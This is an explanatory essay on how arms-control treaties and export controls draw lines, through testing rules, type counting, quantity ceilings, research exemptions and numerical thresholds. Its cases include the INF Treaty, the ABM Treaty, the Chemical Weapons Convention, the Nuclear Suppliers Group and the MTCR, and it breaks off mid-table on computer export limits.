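Under the ballistic rule, a single long flight could take a missile out of the INF Treaty's ban. In 2012 Russia flew its RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, which made it an intercontinental missile for treaty purposes. Several other tests covered only about 2,000 kilometres. Critics suspected that Russia wanted a medium-range weapon and had made the long flight, perhaps with a light payload, to avoid the INF limits, but the American government accepted that the missile fell under the treaty on long-range weapons. In November 2024 Russia fired a medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26.

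### Testing rules, type counting and visible differences

Inspectors cannot test-fire another country's missiles, so treaties base performance rules on evidence that other governments can observe. Testing rules depend on armies seldom trusting untested weapons. Radars and satellites can track a missile test from abroad, and receivers can pick up telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits to its engineers in flight. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encrypting telemetry when doing so would impede verification.

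SALT II, which never entered into force, set a lower ceiling for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside, and a test of one missile reveals little about how its owner has equipped the others. The treaty therefore counted every missile of a type as having several such warheads if the country had flight-tested that type with them. It treated silos similarly. At two Soviet sites, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for missiles with one warhead looked like silos for missiles with six, and the Soviet Union agreed to count them all under the lower ceiling.

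Type counting gives an owner a reason to make exempt versions look different. SALT II negotiators used the term "functionally related observable difference" for a visible feature that affects whether an aircraft can do the restricted job. The absence of bomb-bay doors qualifies because a bomber without them cannot easily drop bombs, but a painted stripe would not, because a mechanic could quickly add or remove it.

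Negotiators sometimes accepted features that served only to identify a weapon. The United States added rounded fairings where the wings met the fuselage on B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles. The fairings, which did not help launch the missiles, let the Soviet Union identify by satellite the bombers that counted under the stricter limit.

The CFE treaty had a similar category for "look-alikes", vehicles built on the chassis of a troop carrier but altered so that they could not carry an infantry squad. These could include command vehicles. Inspectors had to look inside some of them because the important difference was the seating.

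| Method | Example | Evidence used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct measurement** | CFE tanks | Weight and gun calibre | Requires access to the item |
| **Testing rule** | INF ballistic missiles | Longest flight observed | The owner chooses what to test |
| **Type counting** | SALT II silos | One test, applied to the whole type | Counts some items that lack the capability |
| **Visible difference** | B-52 fairings | Satellite photographs | A feature may have no link to performance |

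Treaties have less need for such presumptions when inspectors have better access. The New START treaty, in force from 2011 until February 2026, counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors at missile bases could check a missile chosen at short notice. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, which left each side relying on the other's declarations and its own intelligence.

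### The 9M729 and the Mk-41

From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, and later identified it as the 9M729. The accusation depended on an exception for missiles not meant for use from the ground. Because navies often test ship-launched missiles from land, the treaty allowed countries to test such missiles at any range from a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for testing and look different from launchers for banned missiles.

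In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and had then flown the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test might have been legal with a different missile. Coats argued that together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

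Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly at most 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officials and journalists a launcher and a canister, and said that a heavier warhead had made the missile's range slightly shorter than that of an older missile. American and other NATO representatives did not attend. The display would have done little to settle the dispute, because observers cannot tell from a closed canister how much fuel a missile holds. A short test from a mobile launcher also proved little about the missile's range, since the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly using all its fuel.

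NATO members supported the American finding in December 2018, although the United States had not published the flight data behind it. Later evidence also strongly suggests that the Russian figure is wrong. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

Russia's main counter-accusation concerned the Mk-41, a set of vertical launch tubes that the American navy uses for several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States had installed Mk-41 tubes at a missile defence base in Romania and was building another base in Poland. Russia argued that the treaty prohibited the tubes on land because they could fire Tomahawks there, as they did at sea. Tomahawks fly well over 1,000 kilometres, and the treaty had banned a ground-launched version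 by name in 1987.

The Americans answered that nobody had ever launched a cruise missile from the system on land, that it lacked the software and equipment to do so, and that its purpose was defensive. Under the treaty, if one launcher had contained or launched a banned ground-based missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of such missiles. Ships had fired Tomahawks from the Mk-41 for decades, but those firings did not bring it under this rule because the missiles were not launched from the ground. But the treaty did not specify how different a land version had to be from its naval counterpart to be a separate type.

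Russia thus judged the American launcher by what it could do but asked others to accept a declared range for its own missile. The United States relied on the test record in both cases, which favoured it both times. The American legal case was stronger, but Russia's concern had a technical basis. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land in California. American officials said this launcher was configured differently from the one in Romania. The test showed that engineers could adapt the basic launcher, but not that the base in Romania had violated the treaty.

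Russia also complained about armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned those that deliver weapons. Read literally, this covers armed drones. The United States replied that a drone is a reusable platform that returns to base. The treaty's definition did not include that distinction, which few people had needed to make in 1987.

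### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range, or strategic, missiles. Its negotiators worried that one side might secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles, which it could deploy in unlimited numbers, into such a defence. The treaty therefore covered interceptors built and deployed for an ABM role and any others "of a type tested in an ABM mode". It also banned both giving other missiles and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles and testing them in an ABM mode. The limits of permitted ABM research were disputed.

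The treaty did not define the phrase. In a unilateral statement of April 1972, the United States listed what it would treat as such a test. The list included firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or to an altitude inconsistent with hitting aircraft. It also included tracking a strategic missile's warhead by radar as it re-entered the atmosphere, unless the radar was used only for range safety or to take measurements.

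That exception led to a dispute almost at once. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw the Soviet Union operating a radar from the SA-5 anti-aircraft system during missile tests. The United States feared that Soviet engineers were learning to use the radar for missile defence. The Soviet Union said it was only taking measurements at the test range. The radar signals were consistent with both explanations, so the test record alone could not show which was right. The United States raised the issue in 1975, and the activity soon stopped.

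In 1978 the two governments agreed on a confidential definition of "tested in an ABM mode." It covered any interceptor that had tried to hit a strategic missile, or a target that behaved like one, whether or not it succeeded. The definition did not specify how fast or how far a target had to fly to count as strategic.

The question became urgent after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. The United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, especially a new system called THAAD. Such defences were legal, but a good enough one might also stop some strategic missiles. Missiles with longer ranges fly faster. On an efficient path, a missile reaches about 2 kilometres a second for a range of 500 kilometres, about 5 for 3,500 kilometres, and about 7 for 10,000 kilometres.

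In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two statements that defined the distinction numerically. An interceptor with a top speed of 3 kilometres a second or less was legal if its owner never tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but meeting them did not make an interceptor automatically legal, so each government would judge whether its own system complied. The statements also banned basing such interceptors in space.

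The parties combined a capability threshold based on the interceptor's speed with a rule on the targets used in its tests. Speed mattered because a faster interceptor can reach targets over a wider area. Other governments could observe target speeds with their own radars, and the parties also agreed to exchange information about their systems.

Many American critics of the deal thought the limits would weaken defences against shorter-range missiles, even though the 1972 treaty had never restricted those defences. Some arms control experts worried instead that the limits would allow interceptors that could also work against long-range missiles. An interceptor that can hit a target moving at 5 kilometres a second still has some chance of hitting one moving at 7. That chance also depends heavily on radars and satellites, because early warning gives the interceptor more time to reach the target,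 and the 1997 figures did not account for their contribution.

The statements never took effect. President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. A later interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, supports the second criticism. American and Japanese engineers designed it mainly to stop missiles of short to intermediate range, and it flies faster than 3 kilometres a second. In November 2020 the US Navy fired one at a target representing an intercontinental missile and destroyed it on the first attempt. The 1997 rules would have banned that test, but the United States could still have deployed the interceptor without running it, if it had judged that its own system complied.

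## How treaties exempt civilian work and research

The ABM Treaty restricted what American and Soviet engineers could test, but not their laboratory research on missile defence. Most weapons treaties allow some research, because medicine and industry need it and because inspectors could not enforce a complete ban. But scientists who study a weapon, even to defend against it, may also learn how to make it. The 1954 protocol on West European armaments exempted research without limiting it. Later drafters have usually limited the exemption by the quantity of material, the stage of the work or its declared purpose.

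### Ceilings for the most dangerous chemicals

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons. Laboratories need small amounts of them to test gas masks, calibrate detectors and develop antidotes, and doctors have used one of the listed mustards to treat cancer. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a country make and keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A country may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The general purpose criterion still applies to smaller amounts.

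| Where the work takes place | Purpose | Limit per year | International oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Any of the four | One tonne, the national total | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | The same |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | The same |
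| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | None |

No reaction vessel in the single small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Inspectors can measure a vessel even when it is empty, so they don't have to rely on production records. Article II of the convention excludes this facility from the term "chemical weapons production facility". Without that exclusion, the owner would have to close it and then destroy or convert it.

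Governments don't have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams of nerve agent a year, unless the work is for protection against chemical weapons. About 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is thousands of lethal doses, though far too little for an army. A government must declare a military laboratory that makes one gram to test gas masks, but not a university that makes 90 grams to study enzymes. The distinction makes sense because a government could more easily disguise a weapons programme as defence work than as a university's enzyme research.

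Rules that ignore quantity can hinder ordinary science. Schedule 1 includes saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, and food safety laboratories need traces of it to check seafood. Originally, the sending and receiving countries both had to notify the OPCW 30 days before any transfer, whatever the amount. Members later allowed notice as late as the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less, although swallowing 5 milligrams could kill an adult.

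The ceilings apply only to listed chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), states first amended the lists in 2019, adding the Novichok agents. Until that amendment took effect, research on these agents was subject to the general purpose criterion but had no fixed ceiling. In 2016 Iranian chemists published data on several of them, which they had made in tiny amounts to help other laboratories identify them. The work was useful to inspectors, but it also gave chemists in one more country some experience of making the agents.

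### Small amounts of nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a country can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from its inspections and accounting. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium is one kilogram in total, with the weight of the uranium adjusted for its enrichment.

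The agency multiplies the weight of uranium by its enrichment if the enrichment is 20 per cent or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it is lower. Five kilograms of uranium at 20 per cent therefore use up the whole allowance (5 × 0.2 = 1), and so do 80 kilograms at 5 per cent (80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1). Squaring the enrichment lets a country exempt more ordinary reactor fuel, which needs much more processing to become bomb material. The agency assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb, so an exempt kilogram is about an eighth of that.

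South Korea told the agency in 2004 that its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. They had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. Both amounts were far below the exemption limit, but South Korea had neither requested an exemption nor reported the work. The agency's board expressed serious concern, noted that the experiments had apparently stopped, and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. Although 200 milligrams of uranium is too little for a bomb, the scientists learned something about enriching uranium almost to weapons grade, and a limit on weight does not restrict such knowledge.

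Countries with very little nuclear material can also sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the normal inspections. The original protocol did not require a country to report its initial stock, so the agency had no good way to check that the stock was small. The agency tightened the standard text in 2005, but existing protocols changed only if the country agreed. Saudi Arabia kept the older version until the end of 2024, although it had been building a research reactor for years.

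### Where research ends and development begins

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons, but does not mention research. A laboratory may therefore study how anthrax causes disease. If its staff then measure how long the spores survive in the air, they could be planning a defence or improving a weapon. The convention does not specify when such work becomes development.

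Negotiators of the 1972 ABM Treaty gave more thought to this. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told a Senate committee in July 1972 that the ban on development applied only once work moved from laboratory testing to field testing. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, quotes this testimony as perhaps the clearest definition available. Smith said field testing could involve a prototype or a "breadboard" model, an early version built to see whether a design works. An important reason for drawing the line there was that satellites and other remote sensors could not observe laboratory work.

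Smith said that the Soviet delegation shared this understanding, but *The History of Nuclear Defense and the ABM Treaty* notes that the two sides never sought a formal agreed interpretation. Their rule was easier to verify than a ban on research, but it did not measure how much anyone had learned, since engineers can learn a great deal about a laser without testing it outdoors.

### The 1985 reinterpretation

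The limit became controversial after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. Its planners hoped to destroy missiles with new technologies such as lasers and particle beams, some based in space. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted testing and development of "new physical concepts" as well as research, and restricted only their deployment.

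This claim relied on Agreed Statement D, a text attached to the treaty. If either side creates ABM systems "based on other physical principles", the statement requires the two sides to discuss specific limits on them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty placed no other limits on such systems. On this reading, Article II defined an ABM system as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and Article V therefore did not ban testing a space laser. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) adds that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's articles already covered future technologies.

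Harbour (1989) sets out the replies in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*. Article II describes an ABM system by its function, as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", then lists the parts it was "currently consisting of". The word "currently" would be unnecessary if the list were complete. Agreed Statement D also refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which would be a contradiction if only missiles, launchers and radars could form an ABM system. Raymond Garthoff, one of the negotiators, answered the point about superfluous text by noting that the treaty contained other redundancies and that no rule forbade them.

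The negotiating record is less clear. In August 1971 the White House told its delegation to seek a ban on developing and testing futuristic mobile systems. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that September that the Soviet draft covered "any type of present or future components", and the Americans then dropped their more explicit wording. But the Soviet delegation kept objecting to limits on undefined technology. Harbour explains that the two sides had not yet settled how to treat fixed ground-based lasers, and that the Soviets also feared a vague rule would cover their anti-aircraft missiles.

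That fear had already affected Article II. The Soviets wanted it to cover systems "designed to counter" strategic missiles, and the Americans wanted systems "capable of countering" them. A capability test might have classified some 10,000 Soviet anti-aircraft missiles as ABM interceptors. The negotiators left out both phrases and wrote "a system to counter".

The traditional reading is much stronger when the text and the record are considered together. Even inside the administration, officials were cautious about the new one. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and was now Reagan's arms control adviser, called the legal issue ambiguous in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memo to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. He pointed out that the traditional reading already allowed the whole planned programme, worth $26 billion over five years. The United States was also accusing the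 Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and that accusation depended on reading the treaty as a whole. If the United States started relying on isolated sentences, the Soviet Union could do the same.

A week later Secretary of State George Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said the programme would follow the old one. The Reykjavik summit in October 1986 still failed partly over this issue. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had discussed giving up all their offensive ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev wanted SDI work confined to the laboratory and Reagan insisted on freedom to test.

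In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn said he had found no statement in the ratification record that explicitly supported the administration's new reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Sofaer defended that reading in a further study, although the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that he acknowledged some Nixon officials had implied the opposite to the Senate. Later that year Congress limited SDI tests to those that complied with the traditional reading. In 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on condition that no president could reinterpret it to contradict what officials had told senators.

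### Experiments on less than a component

Even under the traditional reading, the Pentagon argued that it could test anything less than a component, including in space, because Article V applied to ABM systems and their components. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a planned satellite for detecting missile launches. The Pentagon considered the satellite legal because it would be unable to process launch data in real time and so could not replace an ABM radar.

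Critics compared this with Nike-Zeus, an early American system that used four types of radar for different tasks. They said that by the Pentagon's logic, each radar would only have assisted the others and none would have been a component. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that engineers could comply with the treaty by leaving out a capability, then restore it later by adding a few electronic parts.

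Fifteen years after the treaty, Nitze met John Rhinelander, who had been the American delegation's legal adviser. According to a memorandum of the conversation, Rhinelander said the real issue was what counted as a component, more than which reading of the treaty was correct. Nitze had discussed a possible solution with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, which was to list technologies such as lasers and particle beams and set a performance threshold for each. The treaty's rules already used such a threshold for certain radars, three million watt-square metres (power multiplied by antenna area). The two governments never adopted a list for the new technologies. By 1990 the United States had spent about $20 billion on SDI research without formally abandoning the treaty's limits.

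### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. A 1962 American test in Nevada dug a crater about 100 metres deep, and Soviet engineers used explosions to put out burning gas wells. Governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons therefore had to decide whether to exempt nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes.

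The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has "characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Article 18 allows peaceful explosions, including ones with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons". A government must give advance notice of the device's nature and source, the explosion's place, purpose and expected force, and the likely fallout. International observers may watch the preparations and the explosion.

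Brazil and Argentina took Article 18 as permission to build their own peaceful explosives. The United States and others replied that every such device would also work as a weapon, so Article 5 still prohibited it. Observers at a test site could not have settled the dispute, because they could confirm the size of the crater and the level of fallout, but the explosion would also prove that the design worked. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina renounced peaceful explosions in a joint agreement, which acknowledged that peaceful and military devices could not then be technically distinguished.

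The best-known case is from 18 May 1974, when India exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, argued that it had kept this promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb. The following year India tested devices that it declared to be weapons.

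The Non-Proliferation Treaty had already avoided this problem by denying non-nuclear states both nuclear weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices". The 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga took the same approach in the South Pacific. CIMSEC's *Containing the Bomb* quotes its members' promise not to make or acquire "any nuclear explosive device". The treaty defines this as a device capable of releasing nuclear energy "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used", which includes a device intended for civilian work such as digging a canal.

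### Fusion experiments under the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions. It settled for a clause that lets a future conference consider them, but only by consensus and only if they bring no military benefit.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, which leaves open whether laboratory fusion counts as one. At the National Ignition Facility in California, physicists fire 192 laser beams at a target holding a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel, and the capsule collapses until the hydrogen atoms fuse. In December 2022 one shot released 3.15 megajoules, about the energy of three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. The government funds the facility mainly to study how to maintain nuclear warheads without testing them.

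The United States holds that the treaty does not cover these fusion experiments, and governments had discussed such an exemption since the 1970s. Critics answer that the treaty sets no minimum energy and that the fuel capsule does explode. The American position is also harder to reconcile with the country's view that the treaty bans any test explosion with a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however little energy it releases. The exemption still has a sensible basis, because the fusion equipment fills a building the size of a stadium and could not be delivered as a weapon, but it comes from an understanding among governments rather than the treaty's text. The experiments also provide data for the computer models that weapons designers use.

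### Treaties that restrict research itself

Some treaties ban weapons work before there is a device to test. Under its 1947 peace treaty, reprinted in Tanner, Finland could not "possess, construct, or experiment with" atomic weapons, guided missiles or several types of naval weapon. The treaty also restricted the spread of knowledge by banning Finland from employing or training German technicians, including people who had given up German nationality. It did not ban civilian nuclear science, and Finland opened a research reactor in 1962.

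The 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, goes further. Its members promise not to "conduct research on" any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, or to help others do so. They had good reason to ban research, because South African scientists had begun studying peaceful nuclear explosives in 1971 and the government turned the project into a weapons programme later that decade. It built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. A research ban would have covered the project from the start, when its declared purpose was mining and construction.

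Such a ban is very hard to verify. IAEA inspectors mainly look for nuclear material, and a physicist doesn't need any to calculate how a bomb would behave. Even the agency's stronger safeguards agreement, from 1997, does not require countries to report theoretical or basic scientific research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran banned computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices but gave inspectors no specific procedure for checking compliance. In 2017 the agency's director, Yukiya Amano, said its tools for verifying this part of the deal were limited.

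A research ban can be useful even without routine inspections. If a defector or a stolen archive reveals bomb calculations, other governments can call them a violation without having to prove that anyone had started to build a bomb.

### The American biodefence projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed secret American projects that copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to create a biological arsenal. Officials said the aim was to understand the threat. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) lists a production facility for biological agents, a model of a biological bomb and a plan to produce a new strain of anthrax.

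The Biological Weapons Convention allows agents in types and quantities that protective work can justify. The production plant was fairly easy to defend on those terms, because it used ordinary commercial equipment to make harmless bacteria, partly to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The anthrax project was harder to defend. It was meant to reproduce a strain that Russian scientists had reported making, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Such a test needs only a small amount, but a strain that defeated the vaccine would also be a better weapon.

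The model bomb was the hardest to justify because the convention's ban on weapons designed for hostile purposes has no exception for protective work. The US government could argue that its engineers had designed the model to study a Soviet bomb and had no hostile purpose. But the model's legality would then depend on its builders' motive, which a foreign government cannot see. If the United States had found the same object in an Iranian laboratory, it would probably have called it a weapon.

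The White House said the work was purely defensive and complied with international agreements (RFE/RL, 2001). An official statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute (2001) described the programme as developing "vaccines and protective measures", which fits the anthrax project better than the bomb. Foreign governments reacted mildly, according to Brugger, even though the United States had rejected the draft protocol on declarations and visits only weeks before. The United States had also left these projects out of its reports in the members' yearly exchange of information.

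Much of the damage came from keeping the programme secret. Declaring it would not have proved a peaceful purpose, but it would have let other governments ask why a defensive programme needed a bomb. Such questions became more common after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, describes an enormous increase in American biodefence spending since then, spread across many agencies and directed mainly at terrorism. Terrorists might use almost any pathogen, so this aim can justify research on a very wide range of weapons.

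### What inspectors can check and what scientists can learn

| Limit on research | What an inspector can check | What scientists can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity** | Stocks, records and the size of equipment at declared sites | How to make the material, with less practice in producing it in bulk |
| **Stage of work** | Field tests, often from satellites | Most of the science, and how parts work in a laboratory |
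| **Declared purpose** | The place, size and stated aim of an activity | Potentially how to build a working weapon |
| **Ban on research** | Laboratories and documents, if the treaty gives access | Very little if the state complies |

Quantity limits give inspectors the clearest evidence, but they work better for nerve agents than for bacteria, because a small sample of bacteria can be grown into a large one. Limits on how far work may progress suit technologies that need conspicuous outdoor tests, such as missile defence. They are less suited to pathogens, which a scientist can make more dangerous entirely within a laboratory.

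An exemption for a declared purpose lets a state learn the most about weapons when the peaceful activity uses the weapon itself, as peaceful nuclear explosions did. The exemption is less risky when the activity uses only a related material, such as reactor fuel, and inspectors can track it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines purposes, quantities and declarations. It still leaves countries with chemists who know how to make nerve agents. The convention's inspectors need some of that expertise, because the laboratories that analyse their samples must be able to recognise a nerve agent and often need a small amount of it for comparison.

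## Export controls on dual-use goods, computers and software

Laboratories doing research that a treaty permits buy much of their equipment abroad, so exporting governments have to decide which sales to allow. Groups of supplier states agree on export control lists, which cover software and technology as well as goods, and each member enforces them under its own law. A supplier can refuse a sale without accusing the buyer of violating a treaty, so these lists can cover many more civilian goods than a treaty could ban.

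### Nuclear lists and catch-all controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, has two control lists. The "trigger list" in the NSG's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* is so named because exporting a listed item to a non-nuclear-weapon state triggers a requirement for international safeguards. Many entries cover equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, a phrase from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A centrifuge rotor, for instance, is especially designed to spin uranium gas. The word "prepared" can also cover an ordinary item adapted for nuclear work, much as "modified" does in other definitions.

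Some entries combine a purpose with numerical limits. Certain reactors need graphite to slow down neutrons, but steelmakers also use it for electrodes. The trigger list covers graphite only if it is for use in a reactor, is denser than 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre and contains almost no boron, which absorbs neutrons. Buyers can try to avoid a list by ordering a machine in pieces. In a note that FAS reproduces, the suppliers agreed that transferring component parts should not defeat the controls, and promised to keep looking for "a workable definition for component parts".

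In the 1980s Iraq built much of its nuclear programme with industrial goods that were not on the trigger list. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a dual-use list. The list covers goods that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive activity, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Material and Related Technology*. Most entries define goods by measurements. High-strength aluminium tubes, for example, need a licence if they are more than 75 millimetres wide and the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals.

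Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of such tubes in 2001. They were 81 millimetres wide and strong enough to meet the limit. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, while experts at the US Energy Department pointed out that they matched an artillery rocket Iraq already made. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Exporters correctly needed a licence for tubes with these measurements, but the measurements could not establish how Iraq meant to use them.

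No list is complete, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose, such as making nuclear weapons. These controls resemble the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but they depend on what the exporter knows rather than what the buyer intends. An exporter who is convincingly deceived therefore does not violate them. For this reason, American rules count awareness of a "high probability" of such use as knowledge, and officials can remove any doubt by sending a company an "is-informed" letter that names the goods or the customer.

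### "Specially designed" in American law

American export lists used the phrase "specially designed" for decades without a common definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, proposed one in *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) and published the final version in the Federal Register (2013). In its *Specially Designed FAQs*, BIS describes the definition as a "catch" followed by a "release".

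The catch covers a product if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed performance or function. The munitions rules use a parallel definition. LegalFix's reprint of it, *Section 120.41*, gives the example of a small underwater vehicle that carries divers and is specially designed to dock with a submarine. The catch is much wider for parts, accessories and software, and includes anything for use in or with a listed item, even a screw.

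The release then frees a part or accessory if any one of these conditions applies:

- The government has already ruled that the part does not need this control.
- It is a fastener or another minor item, such as a washer, spring or wire.
- It is equivalent to a part in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production.
- Its developers knew that it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products.
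- Its developers had only uncontrolled products in mind, or no particular product at all.

The catch covers a hydraulic pump for a fighter aircraft because the fighter is a listed item. The release frees the pump if an uncontrolled airliner already in production has an equivalent one. If the airliner is still in development, the manufacturer must show, with documents from the time, that it had both aircraft in mind while developing the pump. A company that considers the civilian market only after developing the pump must wait until the airliner is in production for the release to apply.

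Requiring documents from the time of development makes it hard for companies to invent a civilian purpose later, but it also gives them a reason to mention a possible airline customer in the first project memo.

### The missile regime's 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

Seven industrial states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance reflects the size of the smaller regions where countries might fight a nuclear war. An older MTCR handbook describes a "strong presumption of denial" for Category I exports. Members have more freedom to approve exports in Category II, which includes rockets and drones that meet the range threshold but not the payload threshold. The handbook's chapter *Other Rocket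 and UAV Systems* explains that these remain on the list because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones.

Members have to consider how far a rocket could fly with a lighter load, as well as its advertised range. A hypothetical single-stage missile might have 4 tonnes of propellant, 1 tonne of empty structure and an exhaust speed of 2,250 metres per second. The speed it gains is the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass.

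| | With a 1,000 kg warhead | With a 500 kg warhead |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting mass ÷ final mass** | 6 t ÷ 2 t = 3.00 | 5.5 t ÷ 1.5 t = 3.67 |
| **Speed gained** | 2,250 × ln 3.00 ≈ 2,470 m/s | 2,250 × ln 3.67 ≈ 2,920 m/s |
| **After losing 800 m/s to gravity and air** | 1,670 m/s | 2,120 m/s |
| **Range (speed² ÷ 9.8)** | About 285 km | About 460 km |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a range of 285 kilometres, but the missile belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms for 460 kilometres. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) bases range on full tanks and the most favourable flight path, and ignores operating restrictions. For drones, it uses the one-way distance, even though most drones are meant to return.

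Sellers still aim for figures just below the limit. India and Russia advertised a range of 290 kilometres for their BrahMos cruise missile, then tested a version that flew about 450 kilometres after India joined the regime in 2016. Members can also reinterpret the categories. The American Reaper drone easily exceeds both Category I limits, which made it hard to export. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, so that it could sell them more freely.

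### Computer thresholds from 1994 to 2006

Governments have tried numerical limits on computers for longer than on any other general-purpose technology. In the 1990s the United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's design. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, with close allies able to buy almost any computer and embargoed countries almost none. The most disputed limits applied to Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

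| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | What it governed | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 1994** | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer | |
| **February 1994** | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer | Ordinary machines were overtaking the old figure |
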